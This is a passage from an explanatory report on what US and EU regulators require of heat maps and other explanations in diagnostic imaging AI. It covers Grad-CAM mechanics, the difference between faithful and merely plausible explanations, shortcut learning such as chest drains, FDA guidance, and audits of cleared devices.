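# Regulatory expectations for explainability in clinical AI and what they actually verify

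## Explanations of diagnostic AI and the claims that can be checked

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in medical data, such as an X-ray or a set of blood results, and outputs a finding or a probability of disease. Most current systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights adjusted during training on labelled examples. Nobody can tell why a model made a particular diagnosis by reading those weights. Regulators and clinical bodies therefore ask manufacturers to be transparent about their devices, and many devices display an explanation beside the output. An explanation here means anything a user sees as the reason for the model's output on one case. It can be right or wrong independently of the diagnosis, so a correct finding can come with a false account of how the model reached it.

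For example, an emergency department might run a patient's chest X-ray through a classifier, a model that scores the image for each of a fixed list of findings. The classifier gives a high score for collapsed lung (pneumothorax), in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The screen shows a red patch over the upper part of the right lung. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and this patient already has one running through the area marked in red.

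Hospitals use products such as Fujifilm's CXR-AID, which marks suspected nodules, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or tissue instead of air) and collapsed lungs with an overlay that runs from blue for low probability to red for high. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested it against CT scans at the University of Tokyo Hospital. The overlay does not show which of the three findings the software has detected, so a doctor who sees red still has to work out what it marks.

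### How a heat map is made

A heat map, or saliency map, is an overlay that scores each part of an image by its supposed importance to the output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced one of the best-known methods in *Grad-CAM*. Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping, remain the defaults for chest X-rays, according to Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*.

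Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly one visual pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most complex and the grid is coarse.

The network first computes its score for collapsed lung, $y$. The software then works backwards to find the gradients: for every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map $A^k$, how much $y$ would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over the $Z$ cells of a feature map gives one weight for that map:

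$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A large positive weight means that the pattern pushes the collapsed-lung score up. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets every negative total to zero (the ReLU operation):

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one feature map responds to bright straight lines and has a weight of 0.8, while another responds to normal lung texture and has a weight of −0.5. In a cell over the drain, the two maps hold the values 3 and 1, so the weighted total is 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9 and the cell turns red. In a cell over healthy lung, they hold 0 and 4, so the total is −2, which becomes 0, and the cell stays blank.

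Finally, the software stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray, using bilinear interpolation to fill the pixels between cell centres with blended values, and then colours the result.

The stretching therefore produces the smooth outline on the screen. Selvaraju and colleagues used 14 × 14 grids. Qiu's chest X-ray experiments used 7 × 7 grids, in which each cell covers about 2% of the image. A drain and a thin rim of air beside it can easily fall in the same cell. The map also omits anything that counted against the diagnosis, such as the healthy lung in the example.

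In networks that end by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum, the cells of the saliency map add up to the class score before the ReLU step, apart from any constant term. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) describe the map as an exact rearrangement of the class score and conclude that it is not independent evidence about the decision. The sum links the map to the output only at the last layer, where each cell already combines information from a wide area of the X-ray.

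### Feature weights and written rationales

Explanations of models that read tables of measurements commonly list features with weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature an importance value for a single prediction. Using an idea from game theory, SHAP adds the features to the calculation in different orders and averages how much the output changes when a given feature, such as the patient's oxygen level, is added. The values add up to the difference between this patient's output and a baseline, typically the average output. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software substitutes values from other patients, and the choice of those patients affects the result.

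Language models can give written reasons for their answers, called rationales. When a model diagnoses a collapsed lung, its rationale might mention a visible lung edge with no lung markings beyond it. Textbooks list these signs, so the model could produce that sentence from the diagnosis alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the general point that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

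### Four claims about one map

Someone who calls the red patch a good explanation might mean any of four things:

- It covers the abnormality that experts have outlined, here the pocket of air. This is localisation.
- It looks convincing or medically sensible to a person. This is plausibility.
- Clinicians make better decisions with it than without it. This is usefulness.
- It accurately reports what drove the model's output. This is faithfulness.

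*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) did the most to separate plausibility from faithfulness. The terms were already in use, but Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers were conflating them, and that this was dangerous when people act on an explanation because they believe it reflects the model's reasoning. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

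Each of the four claims can hold while the other three fail. Suppose the software marked the same patch at the top of the right lung on every X-ray it flagged. The patch would cover any trapped air there, but its position would not depend on the image, and radiologists would learn nothing from it. Real overlap scores partly reflect this kind of coincidence. Qiu found that a box in a fixed position was enough to pass the overlap test for enlarged hearts. In a related case from the Tokyo study, the overlay covered both a large pocket of trapped air and the cloudy lung around it. Nakamura and colleagues counted this as a missed collapse because the overlay did not single out the air.

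A skin fold can make an explanation plausible but wrong. When a patient lies flat, a fold can produce a line on the X-ray that resembles the edge of a collapsed lung, and skin folds accounted for 10 of CXR-AID's 19 false alarms. A red patch along such a line looks right, but it marks no lesion and steers the doctor towards a wrong diagnosis. If the score actually came from a tube elsewhere in the picture, the patch also misrepresents how the model produced that score.

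An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented example. Their imaginary system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with it because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but the highlighting reflects nothing about how the system reached its answer. Similarly, an X-ray program that drew meaningless stripes on correct outputs and dots on wrong ones would help doctors once they had learned the code, even though the patterns would have no plausibility or localisation.

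In the Tokyo study, residents detected 46.8% of collapsed lungs unaided and 57.3% with the overlay. This is good evidence that the product helps residents, but not that the overlay is faithful to how the model reached its output. The overlay also serves as the alarm, so the study cannot separate the value of the explanation from the value of knowing that the software had flagged something.

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still look absurd to a radiologist. Suppose the classifier responded to a chest drain, and the map accurately highlights the drain. The highlighted patch misses the air around the lung and marks a treatment instead. If the lung is still collapsed, the doctor may reject a correct output because the reason for it is bad. In a patient whose lung is not collapsed, an equally faithful map would help the doctor catch the mistake. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) includes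 an X-ray that the models wrongly classified as a collapsed lung, where all four explanation methods exposed the error by pointing to the chest drain.

Measurements on real models also show that a heat map can get better at locating a tumour without clearly becoming more faithful to the model. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain-tumour classifier with and without a technique that makes its heat maps more consistent. The map's peak fell inside the tumour in 36% of images with the technique, compared with 27% without it. Of three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. The differences in faithfulness were small and came from a single dataset, so the study shows no clear gain in faithfulness, but it does not show a decline either.

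The claims can also all be true at once. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heat maps with two kinds of overlap test and a test that covers parts of the image to see whether the output changes. Every medical vision-language model failed at least one test, while the ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three. So a device might well have a faithful heat map, but someone has to test for it.

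How to test faithfulness is less settled than its definition suggests. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Tests could conflict for the patient with the drain if the drain and the air were each enough to produce a high score. A map of the drain would pass a test that keeps only the highlighted region and checks whether the score stays high, but it would fail a test that deletes that region and checks whether the score falls, because the remaining air would keep the score high.

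### Shortcuts

The drain is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not the disease. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this one by looking through a well-known classifier's mistakes. In the test data, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a drain. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one, was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 therefore overstated the classifier's performance on patients without a drain, who are the ones still in danger.

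The best-known study of shortcuts in medical imaging is *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Several groups had already published classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy, and DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such classifiers in the same way. The positive images were 408 X-rays from journal figures and websites, while the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays at a single American hospital. The models could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to separate positive from negative images, and they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from another hospital system, in Spain.

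Heat maps suggested why, because they only sometimes highlighted the lungs. They frequently highlighted the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray, which differed in style between the sources, as well as the image edges and the shoulders, whose position varied with how the patient had stood. To test whether the model relied on such features, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. When they swapped the markers in one pair of X-rays, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

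DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, but their procedure supports a narrower claim. They used the maps to decide where to look, and the swap showed that the markers affected the output. They also warned that testing at a new hospital may not reveal a shortcut, because some shortcuts, such as cues to a patient's sex, can work there too.

Those classifiers are now dated, but the problem has persisted. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) reproduced the drain effect using different training data. The AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found signs of the effect in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and reports. This is weaker evidence than the earlier results because the gap was much smaller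 (0.840 against 0.812) and the drain labels were unreliable.

### Routes to market and intended use

In the United States a manufacturer needs marketing authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For most AI devices that read images, the manufacturer obtains clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence of safety and effectiveness. The EU has no central agency that authorises devices of this kind. The manufacturer declares that its device meets the Medical Device Regulation and applies the CE mark. For most diagnostic software it must first obtain a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to assess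 medical devices. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system, technical documentation and clinical evidence.

US and European regulators start their assessment from the intended use, the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for, on whom and by whom. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which treats explainability as the degree to which a person can understand the logic behind an output, notes that a clear intended use helps people see whether a device should inform a clinician's judgement or replace it. The intended use also determines what the manufacturer has to prove. For software that moves suspected collapsed lungs to the top of a radiologist's list, the natural evidence is how many it catches, how many false alarms it raises and how quickly it alerts the radiologist. Software that helps a doctor make the diagnosis suits a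 reader study, which compares clinicians' diagnoses with and without the device on the same cases. A manufacturer that describes its overlay as marking the suspected site is making a claim about localisation. The intended use gives a reviewer a claim of faithfulness to test only if the manufacturer also says that the overlay shows what drove the output.

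## What the FDA asks of explanations, and what cleared devices disclose

The clearest requirement for explanation in US device law is part of a test that exempts software from FDA review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals with prevention, diagnosis or treatment, is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the manufacturer must intend professionals to be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

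All of the FDA's detailed advice on explanations is in guidance documents, which are not binding. The word "should" in them marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in some other way. Manufacturers must, however, follow statutes and the FDA's regulations for particular types of device.

### The basis of a recommendation

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current reading of the four criteria. It dates from 29 January and replaced a version from earlier that month. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician:

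- the purpose of the software, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and what quality the data must have;
- a plain-language account of how the manufacturer developed and validated the algorithm, including the general approach (an expert panel, say, or machine learning), the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
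- relevant information about the individual patient, along with anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the inputs.

Most of this information would be the same for every patient. It helps a clinician judge whether the product suits a particular clinic and how often it is right. Only the last item is about the individual patient, and it covers the software's inputs more than how the software used them. The FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient.

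That is easy to show when the software follows written rules. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease by matching the patient's records to a practice guideline. It shows how the patient meets the guideline's criteria and flags any records it could not find. The displayed reason is the rule the program ran, so the explanation is faithful by design, and a clinician can check it against the published guideline.

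A trained model has no written rule to display. In another example, an algorithm uses the age and daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options, such as a CT scan or a breathing test. The clinician reads a summary of how the algorithm uses the two inputs and sees the patient's activity beside that of similar patients in the database. With only two inputs, a clinician can judge the suggestion directly. If a model combined dozens of blood results and past diagnoses, the clinician would depend much more on the explanation shown on the screen.

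The FDA comes closest to asking for faithfulness in an example of software that fails the fourth criterion. The program uses a patient's records, including the latest mammography report, to suggest follow-up after a yearly mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. According to the FDA, it fails because the clinician cannot tell what information it takes from the records and has no details about the datasets, such as whether the validation data were independent of the development data. The clinician also gets no help in understanding the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A list of merely plausible variables would not fit this wording, because the variables must have affected the output.

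However, the FDA recommends no test of whether such a list is right. A manufacturer could use SHAP values to produce the list, but two manufacturers with the same model could take the substitute data from different patients and show clinicians different key variables. Either list would appear to answer the FDA's objection. The only testing the guidance mentions for this criterion is usability testing, which some developers may need to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation.

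One reasonable defence of this approach is that Congress wanted clinicians to use their own judgement, and a doctor who can see the patient's data, the guideline and the trial evidence can reach a decision without knowing how the software reached its own. This defence works well for the kidney program but is weaker for a risk score with many inputs, because the doctor cannot rework the calculation and may have only the displayed reasons to review. If those reasons are wrong, the doctor is reviewing a basis the software did not use.

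No FDA reviewer checks the explanation before such software goes on sale, because the agency does not regulate software that meets the criteria as a device. The government can bring a program back under device law if it finds that the program is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only after notice and a comment period. Otherwise, whether the product needs review depends partly on its explanation, and a manufacturer that judges its own explanation good enough will not submit the product.

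The exemption applies to diagnosis as well as treatment. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, for a clinician to review and finalise. If only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate and the software presents it alone, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements, as long as the software meets the other criteria.

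### Why software that reads images does not qualify

The exemption's first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, however good its explanations are. The FDA interprets "medical image" broadly to include X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, pathology and dermatology images, and even pictures not taken for a medical purpose if the software analyses them for one. A program that only measures or locates a nodule is a device, as is one that detects or diagnoses disease. The same criterion excludes programs that analyse heart tracings, genetic sequences or readings from a continuous glucose monitor.

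If a program takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary with a diagnosis, the FDA does not intend to regulate it as a device. It does if the program also analyses the image to produce those findings. The FDA treats text about other software's output like a written report, so a statement that a cleared detection program placed twelve marks on an image counts as ordinary medical information. An exempt program could therefore base its advice on those marks, and its user could review that basis without learning why the detection program placed them.

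The collapsed-lung classifier described earlier would fail the first criterion because it reads X-rays, and it would probably fail the fourth too. The FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, so a hurried doctor may follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

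Imaging AI is therefore subject to FDA review but not to the fourth criterion. Congress required a reviewable basis only for software that is exempt from device regulation, so a manufacturer of imaging AI can obtain marketing authorisation with or without an explanation.

### Detection marks and heat maps

Part 892 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the binding requirements for radiology software, with a separate regulation for each type of device. The main types are in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Their manufacturers must meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for a specific type of device. New types get their own controls, as in the FDA's 2026 order *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software*.

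*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) sorts the products by what they give the clinician. In comments on a petition to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (ACR) matches these types to their regulations.

| Type of software | Regulation | What the clinician gets |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 892.2080 | A flag on suspicious cases, with no marks on the image |
| Detection | 892.2070 | Marks on suspected lesions |
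| Diagnosis | 892.2060 | A score or category, without marks for lesions across the exam |
| Detection and diagnosis | 892.2090 | Marks, with a score or category |

The FDA's definition of triage software excludes almost any explanation. The agency's product database defines it as software that gives no information from the image analysis "other than triage and notification". One such product is CuraCloud's CuraRad-ICH, for bleeding inside the skull, which the FDA (2020) handled under the triage regulation. Under this definition, the software can alert a specialist to a suspicious scan, but a heat map of the suspected bleed would add information from the analysis and take the product outside the category.

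The evidence for triage software fits this narrow role. FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, which gives the text of the regulation, requires manufacturers to report how effective the triage is, for example whether clinicians get to urgent images sooner. They must also report the diagnostic accuracy of the underlying algorithms, with confidence intervals or a similar measure of uncertainty, and give separate results for factors that could distort the average, such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

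The main output of detection software is the marks it draws on an image. For example, a program might draw a box around each suspected pocket of trapped air on a chest X-ray. Each box is a claim that the patient has air in that spot. Experts can outline the air on a set of test images, and the manufacturer can then count the pockets the program found and the boxes it misplaced. A box over a chest drain with no air around it is a false alarm and worsens the test results.

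A heat map on a classifier can look much the same, but the manufacturer tests the classifier's score for collapsed lung rather than the map. The map is meant to show how the software reached its score, by marking the part of the image that produced it. If the lung has collapsed and the score is high, the case counts as a success whether the map highlights the air, the drain or the patient's shoulder. A manufacturer could replace the map with a random pattern without changing the classifier's measured accuracy.

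A clinician can rely on the test results when using the detection box as a location, but those results don't show why the model placed it there. A network might correctly mark trapped air by detecting the drain beside it, for example.

The FDA could end up reviewing fewer of these devices before sale. In October 2025, a radiology AI manufacturer petitioned the agency to partially exempt certain devices of all four types from premarket notification, the procedure that leads to clearance. According to the ACR, the petition would attach additional special controls to the exemption. Those controls would be the obvious place to require evidence about a heat map, since no reviewer would examine an exempt product before sale.

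### The transparency principles and the draft lifecycle guidance

The FDA's 2024 transparency principles, written with the Canadian and British regulators, are considerations for good practice and have the least legal force of these documents. The regulators define a device's "logic" as information about how it reached a result or the basis for a decision. They say this information is valuable when it is "available and easily understood".

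Neither condition concerns accuracy. A heat map easily meets both, because software can compute one for any convolutional network and anyone can see which areas it highlights. A more faithful account, such as a long list of interacting image features, might be too complicated to meet the second. But the logic has to be correct to serve the regulators' purpose, which is to help users critically assess the device and its output when they make decisions about patients.

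The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what manufacturers should submit when they apply for marketing authorisation. It is a draft, published on 7 January 2025 and marked "Not for Implementation" on every page. It lists heat maps among the features users might switch on or off, and asks manufacturers to describe how such features could affect users' decisions. The labelling should explain any visualisations that "add context to the model output". FDA reviewers would therefore know that a heat map existed and what the manufacturer told users about it.

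The FDA makes its most direct statement on explanations in Appendix B of the draft. It says explainability tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output, but can also "significantly mislead users" if manufacturers do not design and validate them well for the people who will use them. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to validate them "through appropriate testing", but does not define that phrase.

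In Appendix D, the FDA contrasts simple decision trees, which users can generally follow, with deep neural networks. Even with full information about a network's inputs, nodes and weights, users may not be able to fully understand a recommendation, and so may be unable to verify for themselves whether it is appropriate.

This is hard to reconcile with the decision support guidance, where the FDA expects manufacturers to describe the basis of a recommendation however complex the software is, and mentions machine learning as one possible approach. The two positions are compatible only if "basis" can mean something less than how the model reached a particular recommendation. A description of the training data, the validation results and the patient's inputs would then be enough, and a deep network could meet the fourth criterion even though nobody could explain why it gave a particular answer.

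### What "appropriate testing" could cover

Appendix B's warning about misleading the "target user group" suggests tests with users. Appendix D describes such tests, which check whether people can find, understand and apply the information a device gives them. For a complex product, the FDA suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the AI's outputs and what they did next.

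Such a test could catch a badly designed heat map. Radiologists might think red means a high probability of disease when it means a large contribution to the score, or they might not realise that the map leaves out evidence against the diagnosis. But a map can pass the test and still be unfaithful, because every radiologist can correctly understand that red is meant to mark the area that drove the score even when something else drove it.

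Other parts of the draft point to tests of clinical benefit. The FDA notes that reader studies are typically the primary evaluation for imaging devices that aid clinical decisions. A manufacturer could try to validate a heat map by showing that radiologists do better with the product than without it. That would be evidence of usefulness but not of faithfulness, as with the Tokyo study of CXR-AID.

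The draft also gives some support for a wider reading. In Appendix C, the FDA asks manufacturers to address the validation of all outputs in a way that suits each type, and lists bench and simulation studies among the suitable methods. A heat map is arguably an output. A bench study that altered the image and checked whether the map correctly predicted the change in the score would test faithfulness, and the draft does not rule this out. The FDA's examples of outputs, however, are continuous values, categories and risk scores. A manufacturer could avoid this extra work by arguing that the map is only context for the output, which is how the labelling section describes it.

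The draft includes the principle that a faithfulness test would need, construct validity, which is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The FDA may want evidence of it for devices that resemble questionnaires and measure poorly defined characteristics of a patient. The same requirement could apply to a heat map, which is supposed to measure how much each part of the image contributed to the score, but the FDA raises construct validity only for measurements of patients.

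The FDA recommends repeatability and reproducibility studies for some devices, and notes that image classifiers can be sensitive to small shifts, rotations, changes in brightness and random noise. A manufacturer could run the same checks on a heat map. Instability would make the map hard to trust, but consistency would not be enough to show that it is right, because it could be wrong in the same way every time.

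The technical detail that the FDA requests also does not allow reviewers to determine whether a map is faithful. In the draft, the FDA asks for a description of the model, including its architecture, features and training methods, that would allow a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. But two models with the same design can learn different weights and rely on different features, and a map's faithfulness depends on the particular trained model and the method that produces the map.

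Unfaithful explanations are a concern in medicine mainly because they can hide shortcuts, which the FDA addresses directly. In the section on performance validation, it warns that shortcuts are hard to spot when people cannot interpret the variables a model uses. It recommends testing on varied data and reporting results for subgroups, generally defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity, disease variables, and the site and equipment used to collect the data.

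Subgroup testing is a serious alternative to explanation. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the chest X-ray classifier's weakness by splitting its results into patients with and without drains, which requires no heat map. Subgroup results also show how much harm a shortcut does, whereas a heat map can only point to a suspicious area. But somebody has to think of the right subgroup. Drains are not on the FDA's list, although they could come under its final item, other relevant confounding factors. A faithful heat map might reveal a shortcut nobody had thought to look for, but an unfaithful one could persuade developers that they didn't need to test further subgroups.

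The FDA also has another reason to encourage explanations, and it has little to do with errors. Appendix B mentions, without naming a study, that suitable transparency information more than doubles people's willingness to use a device. That is good only if the device works well enough to justify it. The warning about misleading visualisations suggests that the FDA knows this, but its wording would let a manufacturer satisfy the request by testing only whether users understood and liked the map.

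This could still change. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finishing the lifecycle guidance was among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The agency also planned to draft advice on generative AI, and invited comments on its priorities until 30 November. Until the lifecycle guidance is final, its request for appropriate testing is a draft recommendation that doesn't define what testing is appropriate.

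### What cleared products show their users

The FDA does not require manufacturers to offer an explanation, and many do not. McNamara and colleagues examined software that helps clinicians interpret medical images and that received FDA clearance between January 2016 and October 2023. They started from the product codes for computer-aided detection, diagnosis and triage, read the public summary for each clearance, and left out products that used only older techniques. Two researchers reviewed each product. The resulting database covers 140 clearances for 104 products, because some manufacturers had several versions cleared.

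Triage software made up 59% of the products and detection software 19%. Because triage products give only a flag, most products offered no explanation. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage products. Among the products that did offer an explanation, showing a location was by far the most common type. Five described the lesion in words, for instance as round, and five gave quantitative characteristics such as its size. One showed similar cases from its training data. None offered a counterfactual explanation, which shows the smallest change to the image that would reverse the model's prediction.

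These figures describe what appeared on the screen. McNamara and colleagues deliberately took the user's point of view and counted any output that could help a clinician understand or trust a prediction. They put the boxes drawn by detection software in the same category as heat maps, so readers cannot tell from the totals how many products put a heat map on a classifier. Descriptions and measurements raise a similar problem, because a program might correctly report that a nodule is round and 2 cm across when neither fact affected its suspicion score. The clinician may then wrongly take those facts as the reason for the score.

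A smaller study, *The Missing Link*, examined the interfaces of 17 commercial radiology systems with FDA or European certification, or both. Their explanations typically combined categories, numbers and visual marks but rarely made the underlying reasoning clear, so clinicians had to interpret the outputs themselves. The findings suggest that a screen can show several kinds of explanation without explaining how the model reached its result. However, the sample is small, and an analysis of interfaces cannot determine whether the explanations are faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

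In the most recent audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) took a wider scope but applied a stricter standard to the documents. They retrieved 1,105 public summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025, across all medical fields. They searched the summaries for keywords, then read the matches to separate real evidence from passing mentions. Their criteria came from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline with six principles for trustworthy AI in healthcare. They excluded 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence and analysed the remaining 519.

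Explainability was the least reported of the six principles. Only 18 of the 519 summaries, or 3.5%, disclosed a method for it, usually a general visualisation, a saliency map or a highlighted region. Five used the word "explainability". By comparison, 57.6% contained evidence of robustness, such as repeated measurements or tests on different equipment. Disclosure of explainability methods showed no sign of improving over the five years. The yearly share never exceeded 5.5% and was zero in 2023.

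The exact percentage deserves less weight than the overall pattern. Including the 586 excluded summaries would lower it to 1.6% (18 of 1,105). But the first search could have missed summaries that simply described a coloured overlay, because its terms included "explainable" and "interpretability" but not "heat map" or "saliency". Salih and colleagues reduced this risk by also reading summaries without keyword matches. Their coding was also generous, since a supplementary table lists confidence scores as a form of explainability, even though a confidence score shows a doctor how sure the model is without giving a reason.

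Much of the difference between the two audits' findings probably comes from how they treated detection marks. McNamara and colleagues counted these marks as explanations because users see them, and found that they were the usual explanation when there was one. Salih and colleagues looked for evidence of methods that make a model interpretable, and found that hardly any summary disclosed an explanation. The later audit also included many devices that do not detect or diagnose anything in an image. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many cleared devices show heat maps.

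### Undisclosed and untested

Salih and colleagues gave a summary a positive score for explainability if it described an interpretable output, such as a saliency map, but they did not assess the adequacy of the evidence. A manufacturer that mentioned its heat map and never tested it would have scored the same as one that had tested it thoroughly, so the 3.5% is not the share of devices whose explanations had been tested.

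Many of the other 96.5% of devices may have no explanation to test, and others may have one that the manufacturer tested but left out of the summary, so this figure cannot be read as the share that went untested either. Manufacturers send the FDA far more material than the public sees, and the summary omits trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Salih and colleagues warn that missing evidence is not proof of non-compliance.

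A manufacturer could also follow all of the FDA's advice on public summaries without mentioning its heat map. The draft lifecycle guidance recommends that a summary describe how the device uses AI, the class of model, the datasets, the statistical confidence of the predictions and any plans for updates. The guidance also includes a sample model card, a short standard description of a device for users and the public, with entries for accuracy, known biases, failure modes and risks. Neither list includes explanations or tests of them.

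FDA reviewers can learn more than the public because they can ask a manufacturer for additional information during a review, a right the FDA reserves in the draft. Some of them may have asked how a company knew that its heat map was accurate and received a convincing answer. But neither the advice on explanations nor the list of results that triage manufacturers must report mentions a test of faithfulness, so a company would have run one only on its own initiative or because a reviewer asked. A hospital considering such a product has to ask the manufacturer how it knows the heat map is accurate.

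## What EU law asks of explanations, and who checks

Two EU laws are relevant to the explanations that diagnostic AI shows its users. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already governs the devices, and the AI Act will add requirements for them from 2 August 2028. Neither law explicitly requires explanations to be faithful. The MDR has no rule on explaining a device's individual outputs. The AI Act has several provisions on interpreting outputs, but researchers disagree about whether an unfaithful explanation would breach them.

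### Explanations under the Medical Device Regulation

Annex I of the MDR, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), contains the safety and performance requirements for all medical devices. Neither point 17, on software, nor point 23, on labels and instructions for use, mentions the reasons for an output. Point 17 requires manufacturers to design software to perform repeatably and reliably in line with its intended use, and to develop it according to the state of the art, which includes verification and validation. The rest of point 17 concerns faults, mobile devices, hardware and IT security. Point 23 requires labels and instructions for use to give the intended purpose, the intended users, the performance characteristics and any remaining risks.

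Under Annex II, the technical documentation must include "an explanation of any novel features", which describes the product for the assessor. The documentation must also cover how the device works, its risks and the results of software testing. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, which uses clinical data to show that the device is safe and delivers its intended benefits.

An explanation shown on the screen is part of the device, so these general rules apply to it. How much they require depends largely on what the manufacturer says about the explanation.

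Point 1 of Annex I requires a device to achieve the performance its manufacturer intended. If the maker of the collapsed-lung classifier writes that its heat map "shows the areas that contributed most to the score", that is a claim about performance, and an assessor can ask for evidence of it. If the maker writes only that the software "displays a heat map", it needs to show only that the software displays one. Testers would check that the code computes Grad-CAM correctly and lines the result up with the X-ray, but a map could pass both checks and still highlight areas that didn't drive the score.

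The risk rules are more promising because they require manufacturers to analyse foreseeable hazards and reduce the risk of use errors. One foreseeable hazard is that a doctor accepts a false alarm because the heat map looks convincing. Under Point 4, manufacturers must first reduce risks through safe design, then add protective measures where appropriate, and only then rely on warnings and training. A manufacturer that knew its map was unreliable would therefore have to fix or remove it if possible, rather than just tell doctors to ignore it. But the manufacturer makes the first estimate of the risk. Without a faithfulness test, it does not know how often the map misleads doctors, and it may rate the danger as low because a doctor makes the final diagnosis.

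Article 7 of the MDR comes closest to a ban on false explanations. It prohibits labels, instructions and advertising that mislead users by claiming properties the device does not have. A brochure claiming that a heat map "reveals the AI's reasoning" would breach this rule if the map did not. But an authority would first have to show that the claim was false, which requires a faithfulness test.

The clinical evaluation is less likely to expose an unfaithful map. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which national authorities coordinate device regulation, has divided the evidence for software into three parts. The manufacturer shows that the output has an accepted link to the disease, that the software produces it accurately from the input, and that it gives clinically relevant results in the intended patients. Faithfulness would fit under the second, technical part if the manufacturer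 treated the map as an output. But the classifier's obvious output is the score, and a reader study could support any clinical benefit the manufacturer claimed for the map.

### The AI Act's wording

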